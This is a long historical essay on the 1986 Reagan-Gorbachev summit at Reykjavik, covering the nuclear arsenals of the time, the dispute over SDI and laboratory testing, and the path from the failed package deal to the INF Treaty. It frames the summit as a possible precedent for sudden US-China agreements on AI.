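# The 1986 Reykjavik summit as a precedent for sudden AI agreements between leaders

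## Nuclear rivalry and missile defence before the summit

The American president, Ronald Reagan, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years. They left without a deal because Gorbachev wanted work on Reagan's missile defence programme confined to laboratories and Reagan refused. Fourteen months later, they signed a treaty that abolished one class of missile. People who think about how governments might control advanced AI cite the summit as a precedent. If two armed rivals could get that far in two days, when American officials expected very little, perhaps the United States and China could reach an agreement on AI just as suddenly.

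### The arsenals and the logic of deterrence

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked in 1986, the year of the summit, at about 70,300, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Nearly all of them belonged to the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States had 23,317 at the end of its 1986 fiscal year, excluding retired weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now* (Vaynman and Williams, 2005) lists over 40,700 for the Soviet Union. These two figures add up to about 64,000, but *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) puts the combined US-Soviet peak at about 60,000. Retired warheads, which only some counts include, probably explain some of the gap. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996*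 estimates that the Soviet Union had 4,277 retired but intact warheads in 1986.

Negotiators cared less about these totals than about what the warheads could reach. Strategic weapons are the long-range arms each superpower could use to strike the other's homeland: missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. By von Hippel's figures, the United States had about 12,000 strategic warheads in 1985 and the Soviet Union about 10,000. Intermediate-range missiles were based on land and could reach targets across Europe or Asia, but could not fly from one superpower's homeland to the other's. They included the Soviet SS-20 and two American weapons, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile, which the United States began stationing in Western Europe in 1983.

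This second category was lopsided because American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet soil quickly, while Soviet SS-20s could not reach the United States. Gorbachev told his aides that the Pershings were "a gun pressed to our temple", according to Soviet records cited in Blanton and Savranskaya's *Reykjavik*.

With arsenals of this size, neither government could expect to win a nuclear war. An attacker would never find and destroy every missile on the other side, especially those on submarines, and the remaining missiles would be enough to wreck the attacker's cities. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction. Neither side gains by attacking first, as long as both remain vulnerable to retaliation.

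That dependence explains why two enemies agreed to limit their own defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow in May 1972. In the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the two governments reasoned that limits on defences would help curb the race in offensive arms and make war less likely. If one side builds interceptors, the other builds more missiles to get past them.

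The ABM Treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The American system had been inactive since 1976, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*. Article V barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying any defence based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, but did not list research among the banned activities. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice.

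An agreed statement attached to the treaty was open to dispute. In it, the two sides promised to discuss specific limits on any future system that worked by "other physical principles", which in practice meant technologies such as lasers. In the mid-1980s some American officials read this to mean that Article V covered only the technology of 1972, so the United States could develop and test newer devices in space. Defenders of the traditional reading answered that Article V banned space-based defences of every kind.

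### Why a shield could look like a sword

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, Reagan proposed to escape from mutual vulnerability altogether. He asked American scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", according to the excerpt published by the Center for History and New Media. The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called "Star Wars". In Arms Control Today's *A Somber Trip Down Memory Lane*, the arms control historian John Newhouse describes the idea as using lasers, particle beams and other such weapons in space to destroy incoming missiles in flight. The proposal surprised most of Reagan's closest advisers and appalled the British, French and West German governments.

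The reason to fear a missile defence isn't obvious, but an example with invented numbers helps explain it. Suppose the Soviet Union has 10,000 strategic warheads and the United States builds a defence that stops nine out of ten.

If the Soviet Union attacks first with all 10,000 warheads, the shield stops 9,000 and the remaining 1,000 destroy the United States. The shield is close to useless against the attack it is supposed to prevent. If the United States attacks first and destroys nine-tenths of the Soviet force on the ground, the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads left to retaliate with. The shield stops 900 of them, and 100 land. That would still be a catastrophe beyond anything in American history, but a Soviet planner has to wonder whether a future president, in a bad enough crisis, might prefer it to waiting for the full 10,000.

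So an imperfect missile defence is most useful to the side that strikes first. The other side can build more missiles, plan to launch them at the first sign of attack, or act before the defence is ready. Each of these responses makes war more likely. Time magazine warned in 1983 that the run-up to deployment could itself be dangerously destabilising, especially if neither side had yet cut its offensive weapons. Reagan conceded in the same speech that defences, alongside offensive weapons, could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy".

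Gorbachev also feared that weapons in orbit might attack as well as defend. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, a collection of declassified papers from both governments, trace this fear to the Soviet memory of Hitler's surprise invasion. But his own scientists had told him that the system probably wouldn't work, and that decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply if it did. In March 1986 he told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it was time to stop being scared of SDI. The military danger was remote, and he had more immediate reason to worry about losing the ABM Treaty and entering an expensive new competition in a field where the Americans were ahead.

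Reagan responded by offering to share the technology, and he seems to have meant it. According to Blanton and Savranskaya, however, no member of his cabinet believed that the United States could or would do so, and Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, later wrote that military and intelligence officials would never have agreed to open their laboratories. Also, if both countries had leaky shields and kept their missiles, whichever fired first would still come out ahead, so sharing would only give both of them a reason to strike first. The offer makes sense if the missiles are eliminated too, which is how Reagan saw it. He compared SDI to the gas masks that armies kept after governments had banned chemical weapons, as insurance against a cheat or a madman. The difficulty was the period before the missiles were gone, when they and the shield would exist together.

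### Rhodes's account

The best-known popular history of this period is *Arsenals of Folly* (2007) by Richard Rhodes, an American journalist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. *Apocalyptic accumulation of nuclear firepower* (Patsilelis, 2007) describes the book as running from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 to Reykjavik, with most attention given to the 1980s. Rhodes argues that the huge arsenals never had a realistic military justification and that American hawks exaggerated the Soviet threat. He blames Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, for the failure at Reykjavik. He calls SDI "a hubristic dream, a hope, a fantasy" and a way to avoid negotiating.

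Rhodes's generalisations call for caution, even from readers who like the book. He cites work by the political scientist Jacek Kugler to show that nuclear powers lost their Cold War disputes with non-nuclear states about as often as they won, and concludes that the weapons bought little influence. But a sample of disputes leaves out states that backed down early because their opponent had the bomb. He also repeats an estimate that each dollar moved from arms to civilian investment would have yielded 20 to 25 cents a year forever, a return far above historical rates. The historian Timothy Naftali, in The New York Sun's *Reviving the Great Man Theory*, finds Rhodes weak on the causes of the arms race and at times polemical, but praises his account of the summits. Readers can rely less on Rhodes for Reykjavik because both governments' transcripts are now public, and Savranskaya and Blanton find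 no direct contradictions between them.

### What the two leaders wanted

The records indicate that Reagan was sincere about abolishing nuclear weapons, although he had presided over a large arms build-up and many people doubted him. He disliked a peace that rested on the threat to kill millions of people in revenge, and he kept returning to abolition even in private. He was just as attached to SDI, which he regarded as his own idea.

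Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, had a more pressing reason to deal because the Soviet economy could not afford both its military budget and the reforms he planned. According to Blanton and Savranskaya, he warned his aides a week before Reykjavik that without compromises the country would be drawn into "an arms race beyond our power" and would lose it. When a Soviet submarine caught fire and sank in the Atlantic that week, he told the Politburo that everybody could now see what shape they were in.

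Reagan and Gorbachev first met at Geneva in November 1985, at the first US-Soviet summit in more than six years. They talked for about five hours. According to Rhodes, Gorbachev used every argument he had against SDI and made no impression. Newhouse, in Arms Control Today, calls the talks "a dialogue of the deaf". Still, the two leaders agreed to visit each other's countries and jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Reagan had used in a 1982 radio address.

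Two months later, in January 1986, Gorbachev proposed to abolish nuclear weapons by the year 2000. The plan had three stages:

1. The superpowers would halve their strategic weapons over five to eight years and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe.
2. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would give up short-range battlefield weapons and nuclear tests.
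3. From 1995 everyone would eliminate whatever was left.

A ban on space weapons came with it.

The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, traces the plan to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff. He and his fellow drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly reject it. They wanted a strong bargaining position and a propaganda success, and if the Americans did accept, the Soviet advantage in conventional forces would count for more. Gorbachev, however, treated the plan as a sincere proposal. By adopting a plan that came from his own generals, he also made it hard for them to oppose deep cuts later.

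The proposal split the government in Washington. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, told Reagan that it was "largely propaganda" that used abolition as bait to end SDI. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, wanted no new concessions. George Shultz, the secretary of state, told his own sceptical officials that the president thought abolition "a hell of a good idea". According to his adviser Paul Nitze, Reagan first responded by asking why they should wait until 2000. But the allies his envoys consulted were mostly hostile, Margaret Thatcher strongly so, and Reagan's reply in February took up only the intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev concluded that nobody had taken him seriously.

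The National Security Archive describes a review of American arms control policy that went on through the spring and summer of 1986, while Soviet negotiators moved towards the American position on intermediate-range missiles and inspections. The ideas that came up abruptly at Reykjavik in October had been circulating for nine months.

### The September letter

Formal negotiations still made no progress, and a spy dispute made matters worse late in the summer, when the Soviet Union detained an American journalist, Nicholas Daniloff, after the Americans had arrested a Soviet UN employee. On 15 September, during the dispute, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in a letter that his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, carried to Washington. In the translation posted by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev complained that the two sides had not moved "an inch closer" to an agreement on arms reduction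 and that the talks would "lead nowhere unless you and I intervene personally". He suggested "a quick one-on-one meeting" in Iceland or London, perhaps for a single day.

Gorbachev's request was modest. Without going into detail, the leaders would tell their officials to draft agreements on two or three specific questions, for the leaders to sign when he visited the United States. But he also restated his terms on missile defence, which were that work on it should stay in laboratories and that both countries should observe the ABM Treaty strictly for up to 15 years. Weeks before the summit, then, Reagan had already received the demand that would break it up.

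Reagan accepted, on condition that Moscow release Daniloff and a group of dissidents. His officials then prepared him for a planning session. On 2 October, Shultz advised him to avoid giving the impression that Reykjavik was a summit. In the State Department's briefing book, officials hoped at most for a ceiling on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. On 4 October, a Soviet affairs specialist on the National Security Council staff predicted that Gorbachev would be coy and that Reagan would have to "smoke him out".

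That same day in Moscow, Gorbachev told his team to prepare a position with "breakthrough potential" and named the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the goal, as Savranskaya and Blanton show from the Soviet notes. Reykjavik was therefore sudden mostly for the American side. Reagan opened the first session by saying that the meeting was important for making Gorbachev's coming visit to the United States as productive as possible, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986).

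## Two days of bargaining and the dispute over laboratory testing

The two leaders talked alone for less than an hour that Saturday morning at Hofdi House, an isolated building by the sea. Shultz and Shevardnadze joined them at 11:30, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, a timetable of the summit by the department's historians. Gorbachev then read out proposals that went far beyond the two or three questions he had mentioned in his September letter.

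### Gorbachev's opening package

The White House notetaker recorded these main offers:

- Both countries would halve their strategic weapons. The Soviet Union would make substantial cuts in its heavy land-based missiles, which worried the Americans most.
- Both would remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and Moscow would stop counting British and French weapons on the American side. Missiles in Asia could wait for later talks.
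- Neither would leave the ABM Treaty for at least ten years, and three to five years of negotiation would follow. Until then, they could research and test space weapons only inside laboratories.
- They would negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests.
- The Soviet Union would accept any verification necessary, including on-site inspection.

Much of the Soviet proposal came from the Americans' own positions. In *What Really Happened at Reykjavik*, a chapter of his memoirs, Shultz remembers Nitze calling it the best Soviet proposal in twenty-five years. But Perle saw that the Soviet Union could move its missiles from Europe to Asia and later move them back.

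Reagan called the package encouraging, asked for cuts in Asia too, and objected to the part on missile defence. He wanted a new treaty that would override the ABM Treaty. Under it, whichever country developed a promising defence would test it in front of the other's observers and then share it, and both would scrap their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev replied that he wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty and that Reagan wanted to destroy it. They were still arguing about this when the summit ended.

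In the afternoon Reagan proposed limits of 4,500 warheads on ballistic missiles and 1,500 cruise missiles on bombers, for a total of 6,000, and accepted a Soviet ceiling of 1,600 on missiles and bombers, according to the American record of that session. His interpreter said 7,500 by mistake, and Gorbachev queried it. Gorbachev handed over a sheet listing both arsenals and suggested a simpler approach, cutting every category in half. Reagan pointed out that the Soviet Union would still have more because it had started with more. They passed the problem to their experts, who met at eight that evening.

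### The overnight working group

Marshal Akhromeyev, who had drafted the January abolition plan, surprised the Americans by leading the Soviet group himself. Nitze led the American group. By two in the morning they were stuck on whether to halve each category of weapons or aim for equal totals, so Nitze woke Shultz at his hotel. Shultz told him to hold out for equal totals. The group met again at three, and by breakfast the Soviet side had agreed that each country would keep 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles, meaning the missiles and bombers that carry them.

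Reagan had proposed both figures on Saturday afternoon. The group then got Soviet consent to equal totals and to a rule that counted each bomber as one warhead, however many gravity bombs and short-range missiles it carried.

That rule allowed a country to have more than 6,000 weapons. Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States had a little over 200 working bombers. If 200 of them carried 16 bombs each (a hypothetical load), their 3,200 weapons would count as only 200 toward the limit. The country could then keep 5,800 other warheads, for a total of 9,000 weapons. American negotiators defended the rule by arguing that bombers are slow and have to get past air defences, which the two countries had never limited.

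Shultz was delighted with the night's work, but Savranskaya and Blanton, who published the Soviet record of it, find that Nitze's team bargained from American proposals of the previous January and practically ignored what Gorbachev had offered that morning. The group agreed on the numbers for the first cut but made no progress on missile defence. When the Americans said they meant to keep testing defences while both sides disarmed, the Soviet adviser Georgi Arbatov answered that this would require "an exceptional level of trust".

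### The provisional deal on intermediate-range missiles

Shultz thought the results on Sunday morning were the biggest breakthroughs in the history of the negotiations, but he could see that both leaders were disappointed with them.

The two leaders made more progress on intermediate-range missiles. On Saturday Reagan was willing to accept 100 warheads on each side in Europe and 100 outside it. On Sunday Gorbachev kept his offer of none in Europe and agreed to a limit of 100 in Soviet Asia, while the United States could hold 100 on its own territory, probably in Alaska. The Soviet total would drop from more than 1,400 warheads to 100. Shultz whispered to Reagan that this was better than the Americans would have settled for before the summit, and Reagan accepted it as an interim step.

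The deal was provisional because Gorbachev had offered a package, and he wouldn't let Reagan accept the terms on missiles without the terms on SDI. When the foreign ministers met at two o'clock to prepare an extra session, Shevardnadze told Shultz that everything now depended on missile defence.

Meanwhile, at the same table, Robert Linhard, an air force colonel on the National Security Council staff, was writing a new American offer to eliminate all ballistic missiles in ten years, with Perle looking over his shoulder. Weinberger had suggested the idea earlier, and Perle had tried out something similar on Shultz before the trip. Shultz read the draft to Shevardnadze before showing it to Reagan, and joked that any pounding they heard afterwards would be the president knocking Shultz's head against the wall, but Reagan loved the proposal.

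### Three different offers

The Soviet side answered with its own draft, and after an hour's break the Americans rewrote theirs in the Soviet format. The final positions, compared below, come from the State Department's record of the last session.

| | Soviet text | US text |
|---|---|---|
| First five years, to the end of 1991 | Both halve their strategic weapons | The same |
| Second five years, to the end of 1996 | Both eliminate the rest of their strategic weapons, including bombers | Both eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles; the remaining bombers stay |
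| ABM Treaty | Neither side withdraws for ten years | The same |
| SDI work during the ten years | No testing of space components in space; research and testing in laboratories only | "Research, development and testing which is permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
| After ten years | The two sides negotiate a solution | Either side may deploy defences, unless they agree otherwise |

Gorbachev asked to add the sentence offering later negotiations to the typed Soviet draft. The Americans had first promised to observe the ABM Treaty for five years, and for five more as long as the reductions stayed on schedule. In their final version, they promised to observe it for ten years without that condition.

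The disagreement in the second row is larger than it looks, because each side's wording favored itself. The American phrase, "all ballistic missiles," would have left the United States with its bombers and cruise missiles while eliminating the weapons in which, by Shultz's account, the Soviet Union had its only advantage. The Soviet phrase, "all strategic weapons," would have eliminated the bombers as well, but not shorter-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union had about 120 deployed and the United States none. Gorbachev proposed to freeze those and negotiate on them separately.

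After the break, Gorbachev asked why the American text switched from strategic weapons to ballistic missiles halfway through. Reagan said he had received a message upstairs that the Soviets cared mainly about ballistic missiles. Shultz tried to fix this by listing both categories, but Gorbachev thought that made the two halves inconsistent again.

Amid this confusion, Reagan raised the third possibility. In the State Department's record, he said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied, "We can do that", and Shultz said, "Let's do it." The *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, the Soviet version, which a Moscow journal published in 1993, is more detailed. In it, Reagan listed bombs, battlefield systems, cruise missiles, submarine weapons and intermediate-range systems, and Gorbachev answered that they could name all of those in the text.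 In both versions, Reagan then suggested that their negotiators in Geneva draft a treaty for Gorbachev to sign in the United States, and Gorbachev agreed.

Both leaders accepted the abolition of all their nuclear weapons, and the US secretary of state encouraged them. But neither side wrote this into a draft at Reykjavik, where they put only the first two offers in writing. In the exchange about abolition, nobody asked how to verify that all the weapons were gone, or what Britain, France and China would do. Gorbachev's January plan had included the other nuclear powers, but at Reykjavik he agreed to abolition and turned straight to the ABM Treaty.

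### The breakdown

The American text bound both sides to observe the ABM Treaty strictly, but the two governments still disagreed about whether the treaty let the United States test new kinds of device in space. The text looked like a concession, but if Gorbachev signed it, Reagan's lawyers could interpret the treaty as allowing those tests.

Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out the word "laboratory" on purpose. Reagan said they had. He had already offered to leave the question for the next summit, and he now suggested that the negotiators in Geneva could settle it. Gorbachev told him that without the word there was no package.

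Gorbachev's exact demand is harder to pin down than most accounts suggest. His written text banned the testing of space components in space, which, read literally, might have allowed outdoor tests on the ground. In conversation, he insisted that everything stay in laboratories and ruled out tests in the atmosphere too. At one point he offered to mention "experimental" work, including mock-ups and prototypes, as long as it happened indoors. Near the end he said he would sign in two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space, but nobody at the table asked whether that alone would be enough.

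By then they were talking mostly about politics. Reagan said that right-wing critics at home were "kicking his brains out" and that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI. He asked Gorbachev to accept the American wording as a personal favour. Gorbachev said he would have understood a request to buy grain from American farmers, but this was a matter of principle. In Moscow, he said, they would call him a fool if he let the Americans prepare a space defence while he was destroying his missiles. Each complained that the other was turning down a historic agreement over one word. At 6:50 they gathered their papers and left.

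### Why neither man gave way

Shultz believed that the laboratory restriction would have made a successful defence very unlikely, and that even the strictest American readers of the ABM Treaty didn't think it was so restrictive. He had a point, because laboratory tests can't show that an interceptor will hit a missile in flight. Two days after the summit, National Security Council staff described SDI's aim as showing by the early 1990s that effective defences were feasible, according to the State Department historians. A restriction lasting until 1996 would have made the programme miss that deadline.

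The laboratory restriction would have hurt SDI, but it would not have deprived the United States of a working shield before 1996, because Reagan had already agreed not to deploy one until then. SDI was also worth much less than either leader supposed. According to Rhodes, it had barely reached laboratory testing. Krepon (2014), in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Reykjavik (II)*, adds that Democrats in Congress had already severely constrained the programme's budget, and that even its more ordinary parts faced serious technical objections.

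Shultz also thought that fear of SDI had produced the Soviet concessions, and that without it Moscow might stop disarming partway through the ten years. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the programme alive during the cuts. It is a weaker argument for rejecting the deal, because a bargaining chip is useful only if it is eventually traded for something, and on Sunday evening Moscow was offering to give up all its strategic weapons.

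It is easier to judge whether Gorbachev could have dropped the demand at home, because he soon dropped part of it. Blanton and Savranskaya report from the Soviet notes that on 30 October, eighteen days after the summit, he told the Politburo that the new Soviet position would allow tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but not in space. The veteran politician Andrei Gromyko regarded this as a serious concession, and Gorbachev complained that his generals were "hissing among themselves" about what he had offered in Iceland, but the Politburo went along. Even Yegor Ligachev, later one of his conservative critics, had said before the trip that the country could no longer carry the burden of the arms race.

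This suggests that Gorbachev could have compromised more than he claimed in Reykjavik, at least over the word "laboratory". He probably had less freedom to compromise on tests in space, which he still opposed on 30 October and which Reagan's text left open. If he had made the later offer on the Sunday evening, the argument would have continued over a narrower issue, and Reagan might still have refused.

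Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces who watched Gorbachev's press conference as a student in Moscow, thinks the dispute was "rather trivial". He notes in *Watching Reykjavik from Moscow* (2026) that the two leaders had already agreed to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, that nobody properly defined a laboratory, and that the United States had no grand missile defence to deploy ten or even forty years later.

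As a judgement about weapons, this seems right. But Podvig also gives the best reason why the restriction mattered to Gorbachev. In July 1985, a few months after he took power, the Soviet government approved a long list of military programmes that the defence industry presented as a response to SDI. Most were projects it wanted anyway. One designer of Moscow's missile defences told Podvig that his colleagues had greeted Reagan's 1983 announcement with "Now we are in business!" Gorbachev was too new to block the list. Podvig argues that to cut it back later, he needed to show the industry's bosses that he had restrained the Americans. This is Podvig's interpretation and no document proves it, but unlike fear of SDI, it explains why Gorbachev still refused to give way when he already had reason to doubt that the system would work.

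If Podvig is right, both leaders needed the word "laboratory" for their domestic audiences, so that Reagan could say he had kept SDI and Gorbachev could say he had contained it. The word was vague enough to support both claims. Gorbachev tried to persuade Reagan by telling him he could go home and say SDI was continuing, but Reagan thought his critics would call accepting it a surrender.

### The versions and the edited record

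In the popular account, the summit failed over a single word, "laboratory." Klein (2026) still tells it this way in *When Reagan and Gorbachev Nearly Abolished Nuclear Weapons*, as does Rhodes, who adds that Reagan's advisers told him that restricting testing to the laboratory would kill SDI. Reagan himself talked about "one lousy word" that evening. Shultz corrected him, saying that they had been haggling over what the word stood for and that the two sides were also nowhere near agreement on strategic weapons versus ballistic missiles. The transcripts support Shultz's first point, but he overstated the second, since both leaders said they could sort out the weapons categories later.

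Rhodes blames Perle for the failure, but the records only weakly support this. Perle may have argued hard during the last break, after which Reagan apologised for the delay and mentioned that the Americans had trouble getting along with each other. But Reagan himself refused the restriction several times. According to Shultz, Reagan also passed him a note that read "Am I wrong?", and Shultz whispered back that he was right. Shultz had wanted an agreement more than almost anyone else in the administration.

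Shultz's memoir also has problems as evidence. Reagan imagined returning to Iceland in ten years to destroy the last two missiles. Shultz places this daydream after the final break, but in the State Department's record it comes before. He quotes Reagan and Gorbachev agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons but leaves out his own "Let's do it", and in a note he defends himself against critics who said he should have stopped Reagan. The State Department's record is incomplete too. It ends with a polite exchange about Nancy Reagan, but in the Soviet transcript Reagan tells Gorbachev, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway."

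The National Security Archive's *The Reykjavik Summit 40 Years Later* (2026) says that the American side also tried to edit abolition out of the historical record. Drawing on a report by the state news agency TASS, the Russian history magazine Родина describes one case in *Рейган поддерживал радикальный план СССР* (2026). Reagan's staff removed his enthusiastic remarks about disarmament from the record of a telephone call with Thatcher, and the British refused to approve the edited version.

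A presidential directive of 3 November 1986 is an earlier sign of the same thing. Linhard wrote most of it and Reagan signed it, and as Savranskaya and Blanton point out, its account of Reykjavik omits what Reagan and Shultz had said in favour of abolition. The exchange survived in the main American record, though. A notetaker had written it up by 15 October, and that account matches the Soviet one so closely that it is hard to doubt Reagan made the offer.

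### What made the speed possible

The talks moved quickly in large part because both leaders wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and were willing to go beyond their officials' advice. Gorbachev's readiness to concede explains more of the speed. But the talks moved fastest on issues that negotiators had already worked on. Shultz noted afterwards that the two sides had argued over strategic and intermediate-range weapons for years in Geneva, so they had numbers, definitions and known objections to draw on when their leaders finally wanted a deal. They also had senior experts in the building who could turn a leader's remark into figures overnight.

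The two sides had done no such groundwork on missile defence. Shultz blamed SDI's most extreme supporters in Washington, whose fierce objections to discussing it had kept the Americans from properly engaging the Soviets on it. The talks stopped because Gorbachev made every other agreement depend on missile defence, the subject on which the two sides had prepared least and each leader had the most to lose at home.

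## How part of the failed deal became the INF Treaty

Margaret Thatcher telephoned Reagan the day after the summit. She told him he had done wonderfully, but warned that giving up nuclear weapons would be "tantamount to surrender", because the Soviet army could sweep across Europe. *From Reykjavik to Fulton*, a study of their relationship that uses both governments' records of the call, suggests that Reagan wasn't much moved. He recommended that she read Tom Clancy's thriller *Red Storm Rising* to understand Soviet strategy.

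### What the allies and the generals would accept

Thatcher tried again in person on 15 November at Camp David, the president's country retreat. *Camp David* (Powell, 1986), a set of secret speaking notes by her foreign affairs adviser, Charles Powell, sorted the Reykjavik offers into those she could support and those she couldn't. She would back halving strategic weapons and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, though she would have liked to keep some of the American intermediate-range missiles in Europe. She opposed the American offer to scrap all ballistic missiles in ten years. By Powell's figures, the Soviet side had twice as many tanks as the West and three times as much artillery. Western Europe wouldn't pay to close that gap, and nobody could check that Moscow hadn't hidden some missiles. Britain was also buying Trident, an American submarine-launched ballistic missile, for submarines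 due to enter service in 1996, the year by which America was supposed to have scrapped its own ballistic missiles.

Thatcher got most of what she wanted. The joint statement she read out in *Press Conference after Camp David talks (nuclear weapons and arms control)* gave priority to an intermediate-range treaty, the 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons and a ban on chemical weapons. It left out the abolition of nuclear weapons and the elimination of ballistic missiles.

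Reagan's military advisers set nearly the same limit on what they would accept. At a White House meeting on 27 October, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the chiefs fully agreed with the intermediate-range terms, according to Nitze's *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*. They thought halving strategic weapons in five years was risky but manageable, though they could not advise eliminating ballistic missiles in ten. To do that, the navy would have to refit submarines to carry cruise missiles and the country would need more bombers, tanker aircraft and air defences. Crowe had no idea what this would cost.

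Reagan ordered a proper study anyway. *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson, 2025) describes the results, drawing on newly declassified papers. In December the army's chief of staff estimated that modernising the ground forces in time would cost $180 billion. In April 1987 the Joint Chiefs reported that the United States could reach zero by 1996 with no extra risk or with no extra cost, but not both. The national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, did not make Reagan read the hundred-page report, and recommended setting the subject aside until the Soviet Union showed interest.

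Pentagon officials disagreed about eliminating ballistic missiles. *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)* argued that the United States might be better off without them, partly because Soviet bombers would be easier to find than mobile missiles. Ikle worried most about cheating, since the Soviet Union could conceal hundreds of missiles in the last years of the elimination process.

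A signed abolition deal probably would not have survived. The chiefs and Thatcher were objecting to the milder American offer, which left the bombers in place, and abolition would have drawn the same objections and more. Any treaty also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Democrats won control of the Senate in November 1986. The Iran-Contra scandal, over the secret sale of arms to Iran to fund rebels in Nicaragua, broke that same month and weakened Reagan for months. The timetable was unrealistic too. Sokov's *Reykjavik Summit* points out that the two countries later needed seven years just to get down to 6,000 warheads each, and concludes that they would have had to abandon a ten-year plan for zero.

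Reagan told the doubters that Congress would change its tone once he had an agreement. He may have been partly right, because his opponents would have had to reject a signed deal in public. But while the chiefs and the British could both accept the first five years of cuts, neither accepted the second five. If Reagan and Gorbachev had signed, most likely the first half of the deal would have gone ahead and the second half would have lapsed.

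### Gorbachev unties the package

The intermediate-range terms had no serious opponents in Washington or London, but the two sides made no progress on them for four and a half months because Gorbachev still insisted on linkage. He would not sign an agreement on these missiles without limits on SDI.

In early February 1987 a group of former American officials, including Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow. They told Marshal Akhromeyev that Congress would never have ratified the Reykjavik proposals and that the package approach made progress impossible. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev analysed their visit in a memorandum of 25 February, which the National Security Archive (2019) considers the strongest case anyone made for dropping the package approach.

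Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics and said little about Soviet security. In his view, the right was strong, Iran-Contra had weakened Reagan, and less than two years of his presidency remained. If Gorbachev wanted a big treaty on strategic weapons from Reagan, he needed a smaller success soon. Yakovlev also argued that a bold offer would soften Europe's reaction to the end of the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. The first explosion was due the next day.

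The Politburo agreed on 26 February. Everyone who spoke was in favour, including the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, who later attacked the treaty. Gorbachev announced the decision two days later.

Gorbachev could stop making an INF deal conditional on limits to SDI because SDI frightened him less by then. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, partly credit this change to his sceptical scientists, including Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, told a Moscow conference that SDI was "a Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Some historians credit Sakharov with ending the linkage, but Savranskaya and Blanton find evidence in Gorbachev's internal papers that the credit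 belongs to others.

### From Europe to the world, and down to 500 kilometres

Shultz went to Moscow in April with a complaint about Soviet shorter-range missiles. A treaty that removed the SS-20s would mean less to West Germany if the Soviet Union kept missiles that could reach it from a few hundred kilometres away. The United States had deployed no shorter-range missiles, and Shultz claimed the right to match the Soviet number. Gorbachev instead offered to eliminate these missiles too. This "double zero" would leave neither side with intermediate-range or shorter-range missiles. Shultz had no instructions to accept it, and Gorbachev told the Politburo afterwards that the conversation had been "good but empty".

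The offer included the Oka (SS-23), a modern missile that the Soviet army had only just deployed. Soviet engineers had tested it to 400 kilometres, below the 500-kilometre limit, so the generals saw no reason to give it up. To avoid the generals' objections, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze kept Akhromeyev out of the meeting until they had agreed to give up the missile. Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

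The Americans had a stronger case on the Oka than they could prove. Savranskaya and Blanton cite Soviet papers from October 1987 that put its real range at up to 600 kilometres with a modification and include advice not to tell the Americans.

NATO accepted the double zero in June after a heated argument, with Thatcher the most doubtful. In July Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads he had reserved for Soviet Asia, which made the ban worldwide. This removed Perle's old worry that the Soviet Union could move missiles back from Asia to Europe. It also simplified inspection, because inspectors would not have to count permitted warheads and any missile they found would be proof of cheating.

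The last large obstacle was West Germany's shorter-range Pershing IA missiles, which carried American warheads. Washington refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons. On 26 August the chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised to scrap the missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. Reagan remembered privately pleading with him beforehand. Reagan also overruled Weinberger, who wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with conventional warheads.

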